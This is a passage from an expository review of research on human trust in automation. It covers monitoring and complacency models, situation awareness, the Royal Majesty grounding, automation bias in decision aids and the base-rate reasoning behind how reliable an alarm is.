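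cost per minute = c/T + rkT/2

Looking less often makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

best T = √(2c/(rk))

With c = 1, k = 2 and r = 0.01 (one failure every 100 minutes), the best interval is 10 minutes and the cost is 0.20 per minute. If she trusts the pump too much and believes r is 0.0025 (one failure every 400 minutes), she will look every 20 minutes. This doubles the average delay to 10 minutes and raises her cost to 0.25 per minute.

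Other operators might also look every 20 minutes for good reasons. The table compares the two cases above with an operator who loses four times as much by looking, because her other work is urgent, and with one whose pump actually fails only once every 400 minutes.

| Operator | Cost of a look | True failure rate | Believed failure rate | Looks every | Cost per minute | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
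| Well informed | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 min | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trusts too much | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 20 min | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Busy | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Has a better pump | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 20 min | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Three of the four operators monitor equally rarely, but only the one who trusts too much is complacent. The operator with the better pump also trusts it highly and monitors it little, but its performance justifies this. Trust that reduces monitoring is harmful only when it is higher than the automation's performance justifies.

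Counting missed failures would not identify the complacent operator either. If an experimenter scored a failure as missed whenever the operator didn't notice it within four minutes, the well-informed operator would miss 60% of failures while following the best possible strategy, and each of the other three would miss 80%. An operator can therefore monitor perfectly and still have a high miss rate, and operators with the same miss rate can have different reasons for it.

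Because the formula takes a square root, sensible operators would change their monitoring proportionally less than their beliefs about failures, even if trust worked entirely through those beliefs. The operator who trusts too much underestimates the failure rate by a factor of four but only halves how often she looks.

The objection partly applies to the 1993 experiments. When two manual tasks are added, each look at the gauges takes attention away from them, so people should look less, and part of what Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency may have been a sensible division of effort. But the constant and variable groups had the same manual tasks, so those tasks can't explain the difference between the groups. The failure rate can't explain it either. If the best rate of looking rises with the number of failures, the variable group should have monitored at a rate between those of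 the two constant groups, yet it detected more failures than either. At least one group was probably monitoring at the wrong rate. The variable group may have looked more often than was worthwhile, which Moray's later work calls scepticism.

Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a formal standard for monitoring in a multitask flight simulation of this kind. It calculates how efficient each participant's strategy is by assigning penalties to the way they divide their attention. In this model, unlike in the pump example, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. Although this looks like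 complacency, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency that grows with uneventful experience should have made it less efficient.

Bagheri and Jamieson's result seems to contradict Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse with experience. The two results may be compatible, because Bailey and Scerbo measured how well people detected failures, while Bagheri and Jamieson measured how well they allocated their attention. An operator who gradually stops making unnecessary checks can become more efficient and still detect fewer failures.

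The optimal-sampling approach has its own difficulty because the best interval between looks depends on the costs. In the pump example, raising k from 2 to 8 halves the best interval to five minutes, so a well-informed operator who still looks every ten minutes would now count as complacent. An experimenter can set the costs in a laboratory by paying participants for each task, but nobody can set them as neatly for an airline crew, because the consequences of a late response range from nothing to the loss of the aircraft. People also don't look at fixed intervals. When they watch a bank of dials, their chance of looking at a particular one depends on its pointer's position and speed.

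Comparing how often the same person looks at several displays avoids some of these problems, because it shows whether she looks most at the display that needs it most. Foroughi and colleagues did this in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019). Ninety-six participants supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They divided their attention about equally among the three. If the displays had equally many events and equally serious failures, the square-root rule would have them look at the 70% display about 2.4 times as often as the 95% one, since its failure rate is six times as high. Reliability also hardly affected how well they detected failures, but they did worse when the workload was high.

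Participants in this experiment failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm attracts the operator's attention, so she only has to judge whether it is correct, but a miss produces no signal, so she will find it only if she happens to look. Poor monitoring therefore does most of its harm when operators assume that no alarm means no problem, and much less when they act on alarms without checking them.

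### Does trust predict where people look?

None of this establishes that trust itself changes monitoring, since reliability, workload and experience could all affect monitoring without involving trust. Bailey and Scerbo also measured trust, and in both of their studies it went up and monitoring got worse as the automation became more reliable. Their article seems to derive from Bailey's 2004 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*. Bailey also found there that operators who reported higher trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall.

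These results are in the direction the trust explanation predicts. But much of the evidence comes from changing reliability, which affects more than trust. A participant with better automation also has fewer failures to look for and gets less practice at spotting them. The dissertation's comparison between operators is more relevant, but trust there is correlated with confidence and habits of use, and any of the three could be the cause. Both works also rely on detection, so Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to them.

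Hergeth and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, used eye tracking to measure directly where 35 people looked while a simulated car drove itself and they did a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. Drivers who reported more trust in the automation looked up to monitor it less often. Drivers whose trust rose during the session also tended to monitor it less as the session went on. The second result is more informative because fixed differences between drivers can't explain it.

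The link between trust and looking thus appears more consistent than the link between trust and use, which averaged only about 0.15 in Patton's review. One possible reason is that glancing takes almost no effort and drivers do it often, so small changes in attitude can show up in how often they look. Switching automation on or off is a larger and rarer decision that depends on many other things. The side task that Hergeth and colleagues gave drivers probably also strengthened the link between trust and looking. According to the attentional model, trust should affect looking most when something else competes for the driver's visual attention.

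Hergeth and colleagues suggest that gaze measures trust more directly than other behaviour does. Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measure trust by combining gaze with the electrical activity of the skin, which changes when a person is aroused. They do so because questionnaires are hard to use outside the laboratory. A car that could estimate its driver's trust might warn a driver who trusted it too much. But gaze, like other behavioural measures of trust, can't show whether trust affects monitoring.

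Where operators look also depends heavily on their task. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026), a study of young men, compared manual, semi-automatic and automatic control. Participants spent 0.4% of their looking time on the mechanical instruments under manual control, 32% under semi-automatic control and 7% under automatic control. The drop from 32% to 7% doesn't by itself show greater trust, because participants had different tasks in the two modes. Researchers can treat a difference in gaze as evidence about trust only when the task stays the same.

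Most of these studies last an hour or two, but the attentional model predicts that complacency builds up with long, uneventful use. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) is designed to examine this. Drivers make repeated trips through a city in partially automated mode and report their trust before and after each one, while the researchers record their gaze and their responses to system failures. Some drivers encounter the system's limits and others don't, which roughly corresponds to the model's two kinds of experience. But the two groups come from separate studies, so any difference between them could have another cause. The car also has a driver monitoring system that gives warnings in stages, so drivers may watch the road to avoid a warning even if they trust the automation completely.

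Differences in risk make it harder to tell whether trust affects monitoring. In *How Can I Trust You* (2025), 40 participants wore eye-tracking glasses during one automated drive with high risk and one with low risk. Average trust was 3.77 in the high-risk drive and 5.72 in the low-risk drive, a very large difference. If drivers look at the road more when the risk is high, the reason might be lower trust, or it might be that a late response does more harm on a dangerous road. In the pump example, a higher k likewise means the operator should look more often, even if their opinion of the pump stays the same.

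## How are trust and situation awareness related?

The engineer Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness is the best known, divides it into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. An operator can check a gauge every minute and still not understand what its reading means, so even if trust reduces monitoring, it may or may not reduce situation awareness.

Suppose an air traffic controller uses software that recommends manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. At the first level of situation awareness, she knows each aircraft's altitude and heading. At the second, she understands that two of them are converging. At the third, she predicts that they will come too close in two minutes unless one climbs.

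Trust could affect each level differently. A controller who trusts the software may look at the radar less and fail to see that a third aircraft has begun to descend. Or she may see the third aircraft but assume that the software has allowed for it. She may also expect the recommended climb to be safe because earlier recommendations were, without working out where it will take the aircraft. An eye tracker could detect only the first effect, because her gaze might be normal in the other two cases.

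Trust can also improve situation awareness. If the software handles routine conflicts well, a controller who leaves them to it has more time to follow the rest of the airspace. But she also has to keep track of the software. Endsley distinguishes awareness of the automation's state from awareness of the state of the system it controls, and the controller could know where every aircraft is without knowing that the software has stopped receiving altitude data.

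### Stopping the task to ask questions

Endsley also developed the standard way to measure awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation at that instant. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives an example from an air traffic experiment: "what is the relative altitude of SQ 459?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's records. Other questions can test the higher levels of awareness, for instance by asking which two aircraft will come too close next.

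This method measures what operators know rather than how aware they feel, and it can do so before anything goes wrong. But it depends on memory. A controller who can read an altitude off the screen whenever she needs it has no reason to memorise it, so she may score badly. Repeated questions may also teach participants what to memorise. The method also requires freezing the task, which is impossible on a ship at sea, so researchers are largely confined to simulations.

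A total score can also hide a critical gap. Suppose an experimenter asks a ship's officer for the ship's speed, heading and position, the wind direction and the number of vessels nearby. An officer who gets only the position wrong scores 80%, even though not knowing the position could cause the ship to run aground.

### What happens as automation does more of the work

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people's awareness during a navigation task done with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control people kept over the decisions, and then the expert system failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control strongly influenced how much awareness people lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, because people were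 following the system's decisions instead of making their own.

Later researchers call the amount of a task that a machine does its degree of automation. Wickens gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions with other aircraft. At a low degree of automation, the aid shows all nearby traffic. At a somewhat higher degree, it shows only the most threatening aircraft. At a higher degree still, it also suggests what to do, such as climbing or turning left. At the highest degree, it gives a single command to climb and may carry it out.

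Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by results, and counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, using Kendall's τ.

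| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Wickens compares this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

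The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The average decrease was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) in a test that looked only for a decrease. A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.10. Onnasch and colleagues advised caution about awareness, and Wickens later called the effect weak. Johnson (2025), however, cites the meta-analysis as evidence of a clear trade-off in which higher degrees of automation degrade awareness.

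One of the two exceptions may explain why the results vary. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found higher awareness and lower workload when the machine selected among the options. Operators with less to decide may have more attention left for following the situation.

Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these experiments, but judging by the values for individual experiments, this average seems to cover only two.

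Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, so it is also uncertain how far the results apply to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

### Two routes to lost awareness

The meta-analysis did not examine trust. More automation could reduce awareness because operators come to trust the machine and stop watching it, or because they no longer do the task themselves, whether or not they trust the machine. A passenger who has ridden to a friend's house ten times may be unable to find it alone, even if he watched the road all the way and didn't trust the driver. Wickens links this second explanation to the generation effect, in which people remember things better if they produced them themselves.

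The two routes lead to different predictions, at least in their pure forms.

| | The operator looks less because she trusts the automation | The automation has taken over her part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| What she loses first | Perception | Understanding |
| Where she looks | Less often at the automated task | Possibly where she looked before |
| Her trust falls, but the automation stays the same | Awareness recovers | Awareness stays low |
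| She makes the decisions again, but her trust stays the same | Awareness stays low | Awareness recovers |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits the second route better. People with full automation understood the situation less well than people who navigated without help, but they perceived its elements about as well. If they had stopped looking, their perception should have been worse too. This is probably the best evidence that automation can reduce awareness without complacency, though it comes from a single task.

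Wickens also describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that gives some support to the idea that operators look less. Participants moved the arm past hazards to a target in one of three ways: by hand, with an orange line that showed the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. Performance with the autopilot had been the best on the earlier trials but was the worst on this one.

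Wickens attributes the failures to participants looking less at the process when more of it was automated. He and his colleagues predicted the size of the effect with a model of where people look. In the model, people look more at a display if it stands out, if they expect something to happen there and if the information is valuable, and less if looking takes effort. The model has no separate term for trust. Expecting no failures is close to trusting the automation. But people also look less at a reliable display because little happens there, so the experiment can't show that participants' attitude to the automation had to change for them to look less.

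The study by Hergeth and colleagues links trust to looking: the more drivers trusted the car, the less often they looked up. But the study measured gaze, and a driver may need only a few glances to understand an empty road. Drivers also don't always look away more when a car takes over part of the driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

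None of the experiments above fully separated the two routes, which would require varying trust and control independently. A researcher could give each participant one of two accounts of the same automation's record, let half of each group make the decisions themselves, and then freeze the simulation to measure awareness in all four groups.

A system can also improve operators' awareness without returning decisions to them. Wickens reports on 48 people with air traffic control experience who used software that recommended how to resolve conflicts. The software worked perfectly at first, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. They answered more questions testing their awareness correctly than the other participants did, and the software's first failure affected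 their performance much less. Better awareness may explain the smaller effect, but the display also showed the information participants needed to recognise that the advice was wrong.

### Can better awareness change trust?

Situation awareness may also affect trust, since an operator who knows more about a situation can judge the automation better. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) varied how much information drivers of an automated vehicle received while they did another task. Drivers in the condition with the most information got an update on the situation and a suggested course of action. In the University of Michigan's *Building trust between driverless car and driver*, Robert says the aim is to find a balance in which drivers do well at the other task but stay aware enough to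 take back control.

Petersen and colleagues found that awareness increased drivers' trust, both reported and shown in their behaviour. It also changed how trust affected the drivers, who did better at the other task. However, the information could have raised trust directly rather than through awareness. A car that correctly announces a stopped vehicle ahead shows that it can detect one, and a suggested action helps the driver decide as well as giving information about the road. Better performance on the other task also has a possible drawback, because a driver may achieve it by paying less attention to the car.

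Whether awareness raises or lowers trust should depend on how well the automation performs. A driver who sees that the car has failed to detect a cyclist, for example, should trust it less. Awareness will therefore tend to raise trust in experiments where the automation mostly works and lower it where the automation mostly fails. In both cases, awareness should improve calibration, which is how well trust matches the automation's reliability.

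The same applies to teams of people and AI systems. Johnson draws on a tradition that treats the human and the machine as one cognitive unit. On this view, the person doesn't have to remember everything the machine can supply, but she must know which information the machine is using and whether it is current. If she is wrong about either, she may trust the system when she shouldn't, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*.

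### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) describes what followed. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known position. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship slowly drifted west. At 22:25 on 10 June it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

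According to the NTSB's timings, about 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of satellite data and the ship's grounding. Lee and See give the time off course as 24 hours, which is too short. The NTSB also writes that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, but that is roughly the length of the whole voyage.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions off the same screen every hour to plot them on a chart, but none of them noticed the letters. This was a failure of perception, and trust may have contributed to it, since the system had been reliable for three and a half years. But the officers probably couldn't have heard the chirp from the console even if they had distrusted the receiver.

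They also relied on an alarm that was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. This alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal was poor, so its silence seemed to mean that all was well. Once the cable was loose, however, both positions were dead-reckoning estimates from the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and the alarm stayed silent. The hourly plots were no better as a check, because the officers took those positions from the GPS receiver too. The ship's independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems, perhaps because the GPS had been so reliable that a second source seemed unnecessary.

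As the ship approached land, the officers saw signs of the error but misunderstood them. At about 18:45, the chief officer detected a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but the position displays led him to think he didn't need to.

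The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that he had. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

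His trust in the GPS seems to have made him discount these observations, any of which could have reduced that trust. The position display also shaped his projection of what would happen next, since a ship in the traffic lane would have had deep water ahead.

The NTSB's explanation includes both routes to lost awareness. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, and also wrote that automation had put the watch officer "out of the control loop", passively monitoring a position he would once have worked out himself. Nobody measured the officers' trust, so the case can't show which route mattered more. There were other causes too. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The cruise line had also not bought the manufacturer's training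 in how to use the navigation system.

### Do "complacency" and "loss of awareness" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, argue that terms like "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency" merely rename the outcome. For example, an investigator finds that a crew did not notice their ship was off course, calls this a loss of situation awareness, and then gives that loss as the reason they did not notice. "Complacency" is just as circular if the only evidence for it is that someone missed a failure. Dekker and Hollnagel call such concepts folk models because they sound familiar, they fit almost any accident, and nobody can say what evidence would count against them.

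In their reply, *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cited a large body of experiments on all three concepts and argued that researchers can measure each one separately from performance. A pilot with a good autopilot, for example, may have a perfect flight despite poor awareness, so awareness can't be just another name for performance. The poor awareness would become apparent only if something unexpected happened.

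This reply works for experiments that measure awareness before the automation fails. The operator's answers during a freeze don't depend on how she later copes with a failure, so they might not predict it. In a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, which the meta-analysis includes, people recovered less well from failures when they had more automation, but their awareness didn't change significantly. This is evidence against explaining every poor recovery by lost awareness, but it is also evidence that awareness and recovery are different things. Complacency can also be measured separately from how operators cope with failures if researchers compare their monitoring with a standard, as Moray and Inagaki proposed.

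The reply does not justify every use of the terms. Six years later, Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors as indirect evidence of lost awareness. This method gives an operator a low awareness score because she followed wrong advice, so the score can't explain why she followed it. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection therefore applies to part of the evidence behind the average of −0.29.

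It also applies to many accident investigations, where nobody measured awareness in advance. Saying that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers lost awareness of their position just means that they didn't know where they were. More specific findings, such as that the alarm compared two estimates from the same instruments, explain much more. The claim that the second officer trusted the GPS too much also adds information, because his testimony gives some independent evidence of what he believed when he failed to find the buoy.

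Even where the reply succeeds, it only supports treating trust and situation awareness as separate concepts. Researchers can measure both well and still not know whether one causes the other.

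## When does trust improve decisions, and when does it harm them?

A person who doesn't understand a situation can still make the right decision by following automation that is right. Whether trust improves her decisions therefore depends on how accurate the automation is compared with her, and on whether she can tell when it is wrong.

Suppose an inspector classifies metal parts as cracked or sound, and software also classifies each part. She is right 75% of the time and the software 85%. Their errors are independent, so the parts that the software gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. Out of 400 parts, both are right on 255 and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 130, and the software is right on 85 of those, or 65%. If the software's accuracy fell to 60%, they would disagree on 180 parts, and it would be right on only 60 of those.

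| What she does when they disagree | Her accuracy if the software is 85% accurate | Her accuracy if the software is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the software half the time, at random | 80% | 67.5% |
| Always follows the software | 85% | 60% |
| Follows the software only when it is right | 96% | 90% |

If she is right with probability p, the software is right with probability a, and she follows it in a random share f of their disagreements, then

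accuracy = p + f(a − p)

This holds even if their errors aren't independent. If trusting the software more makes her follow it more often, f goes up. Her decisions then improve if the software is better than she is and get worse if it is worse. The wider the gap between them, the larger the effect.

A person cannot reach the last row of the table just by trusting the software more or less in general, because she has to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Even partial success takes some skill. With the 85% software, she could gain by overruling 45 wrong verdicts and lose by overruling 85 right ones, so overruling helps only if she rejects those wrong verdicts at nearly twice the rate of those right ones. If she rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, she reaches 88.5%, which is better than always following the software.

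### Following wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people doing the same task without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a program that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the program sometimes wasn't.

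Out of 100 events, the program failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the program missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the program also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the map or gauges contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

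Despite these errors, the students with the program did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. The abstract of the journal article reports that students without the program outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events where the program failed. By Skitka's averages, students with the program gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If those rates stayed the same, the program would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even an incorrect one.

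The errors are hard to attribute to excessive trust, because the students underestimated the program. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Many of them followed the program when it contradicted the gauges, even though they thought it made mistakes and knew the gauges were perfect.

Their beliefs may still have mattered. Students who thought the program gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44), although Skitka describes this relationship the other way round in the text, apparently by mistake. But the students gave their estimates after the flights. Someone who spotted a wrong instruction would have ignored it and raised her estimate, so the correlation doesn't show that distrust protected anyone. Students who felt that the program relieved them of responsibility for the events followed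 more of its wrong instructions, and this correlation was stronger (r = 0.66).

Pilots have made the same kind of error despite holding sensible opinions about the automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine on would have been safer.

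There are at least two ways to reach such a decision. The pilot may never look at the other indicators, or she may look at them and still trust the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students both kinds of information. They imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, each time knowing how reliable both were. Their choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

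Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they fail to check, not because they prefer the computer's answer. However, the students in this study were given a description of the conflict and had nothing else to do, whereas a pilot has to notice the conflict while flying.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded what people checked before they decided. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. Forty-two of them had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the experimenters told them to verify each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 14 students without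 an aid got that fault wrong.

Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as though nothing in the readings had surprised them.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report the readings. Three of those four recalled a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the flow on their screens had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid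 and followed it anyway.

Automation bias therefore includes several failures. A student may skip the check, look at a reading without taking it in, or understand it and reject it. Only the last is a decision to believe the machine over the evidence, and it was the rarest of the three. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the word "over-reliance" misrepresents the causes of these errors and so encourages remedies, such as more training, that don't address all of those causes.

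Manzey and colleagues also asked students in two of the four groups how much they trusted the aid as the session went on. After the aid failed at the very start for one group, the students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its initial level. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered, so their trust ratings alone would not have predicted how carefully they checked. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who had not seen an early failure. Across all four groups, two of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

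The harm from trusting an aid depends on how it fails as well as on its past reliability. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people an aid for a simulated process-control task. After a period of perfect advice, the aid either gave wrong advice or gave none, without warning. Correct advice had made diagnoses faster and more accurate and had reduced workload. Both failures reversed these gains, but wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice did. One likely reason is that an operator who gets no advice knows she has to diagnose the fault herself, while one who gets wrong advice sees no sign on the screen that it is less reliable than before.

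Experts show the same pattern. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made correct decisions more often when an aid correctly identified the problem, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong. They did even worse if the wrong aid also recommended what to do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

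### Rejecting good advice

Ignoring correct automation can be just as harmful. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, give the example of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane that collided in 2002. Automated systems on both aircraft warned of the danger and told the cargo crew to descend and the passenger jet's crew to climb. The cargo crew descended, but the passenger jet's crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Pearson and colleagues attribute the collision partly to a decision to trust the human source over the automated one.

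Such decisions are harder when the automation is often wrong, as alarms for rare events usually are. Suppose one case in 1,000 is an emergency, and an alarm detects 99% of emergencies but also sounds in 5% of the other cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 emergencies, and the alarm will detect 99 of them. It will also sound in 4,995 of the 99,900 other cases, so only about 2% of its 5,094 alarms will be real.

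The same device is almost always right when it stays silent, since only one of its 94,906 silent cases is an emergency. A well-informed nurse would therefore rely on its silence but doubt its alarms, and a single trust score would not show this difference.

Improving the alarm's detection rate would hardly change her opinion, because even if it detected every emergency, the share of real alarms would still be about 2%. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of cases instead would raise that share to about 17%. Overall accuracy is no guide either, because a broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of cases, compared with 95% for this one.

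Should the nurse ignore an alarm that is probably false? It depends on the costs. If responding costs c and ignoring a real emergency costs L, she should respond whenever

0.019 × L > c

which means whenever a missed emergency is more than about 51 times as costly as a wasted response. Walking over to a patient's bed easily passes this test when the patient's life may be at risk. Evacuating the ward might not, at least until she has looked for smoke. A nurse whose distrust of the alarm is perfectly calibrated would thus still make a bad decision if she stayed in her chair because the alarm was probably false. Calibrated trust gives her the right probability, but she has to weigh the consequences as well.

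Wickens and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments with alarms suggests that false alarms do more damage than misses. This resembles their own finding that wrong advice is worse than none, but the reasons are probably opposite. False alarms do harm mainly by making operators trust the alarm too little, while wrong advice does harm mainly because operators trust the aid too much. Making an alarm harder to trigger, to reduce false alarms, also produces more misses, which participants in Foroughi and colleagues' study were much worse at catching than false alarms.

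Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, estimated that aids stop helping when their reliability falls below about 70%. This is a useful average, but the threshold depends on how accurate the person is without the aid. In the inspection example, following the software stops being worthwhile below 75%, because that is how often the inspector is right on her own. A beginner who is right 55% of the time would benefit from a 65% accurate aid, while an expert who is right 95% of the time would do worse by following a 90% accurate aid whenever they disagree. For rare events, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an aid is worth following, as the example of the 95% accurate alarm shows.

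People could ignore a poor aid, and then it would only distract them. So if poor aids do make people perform worse than they would without them, some people must be depending on them more than they should. Above the threshold, the danger is ignoring the aid. Most of Dzindolet and colleagues' students bet on their own answers even after learning that the detector had done far better. If one of them was right on 75% of slides and bet on her own answers instead of a 90% detector's, she would give up 15 percentage points of accuracy, as much as the inspector loses by always following the 60% software.

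### When a person and a machine disagree

In the 2002 collision, the crew received contradictory advice from two sources. Pearson and colleagues studied this kind of conflict with 126 undergraduates, who had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showed where bombs had gone off and which areas the enemy held, and it made one route look safest. In a video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. After choosing, the students rated the workload, the risk, and their trust in the map and the officer.

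Students who found the workload higher trusted the map less, and those who thought the risk was higher trusted the officer more. Students who were more trusting in general trusted both more. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their choices of route also did not vary significantly with workload or risk, even though their trust did.

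The study's design may explain much of this. Each student made only one choice, which is a coarse measure of dependence. The students also rated their trust after choosing, so someone who had taken the officer's route may have rated him more highly to justify that choice. The map displayed information but never stated a recommendation, so some students may not have felt they were overruling an adviser.

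The experiment can't show whether trust led to better decisions, because Pearson and colleagues did not report whether any route was correct. A student who followed the officer might have been relying on him too much or making good use of what he knew. The results also conflict with those of an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, in which 40 participants did the same convoy task and relied more on the automation when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues point out that Lyons and Stokes measured only reliance, and that the officer's recommendations may not have been consistent across trials.

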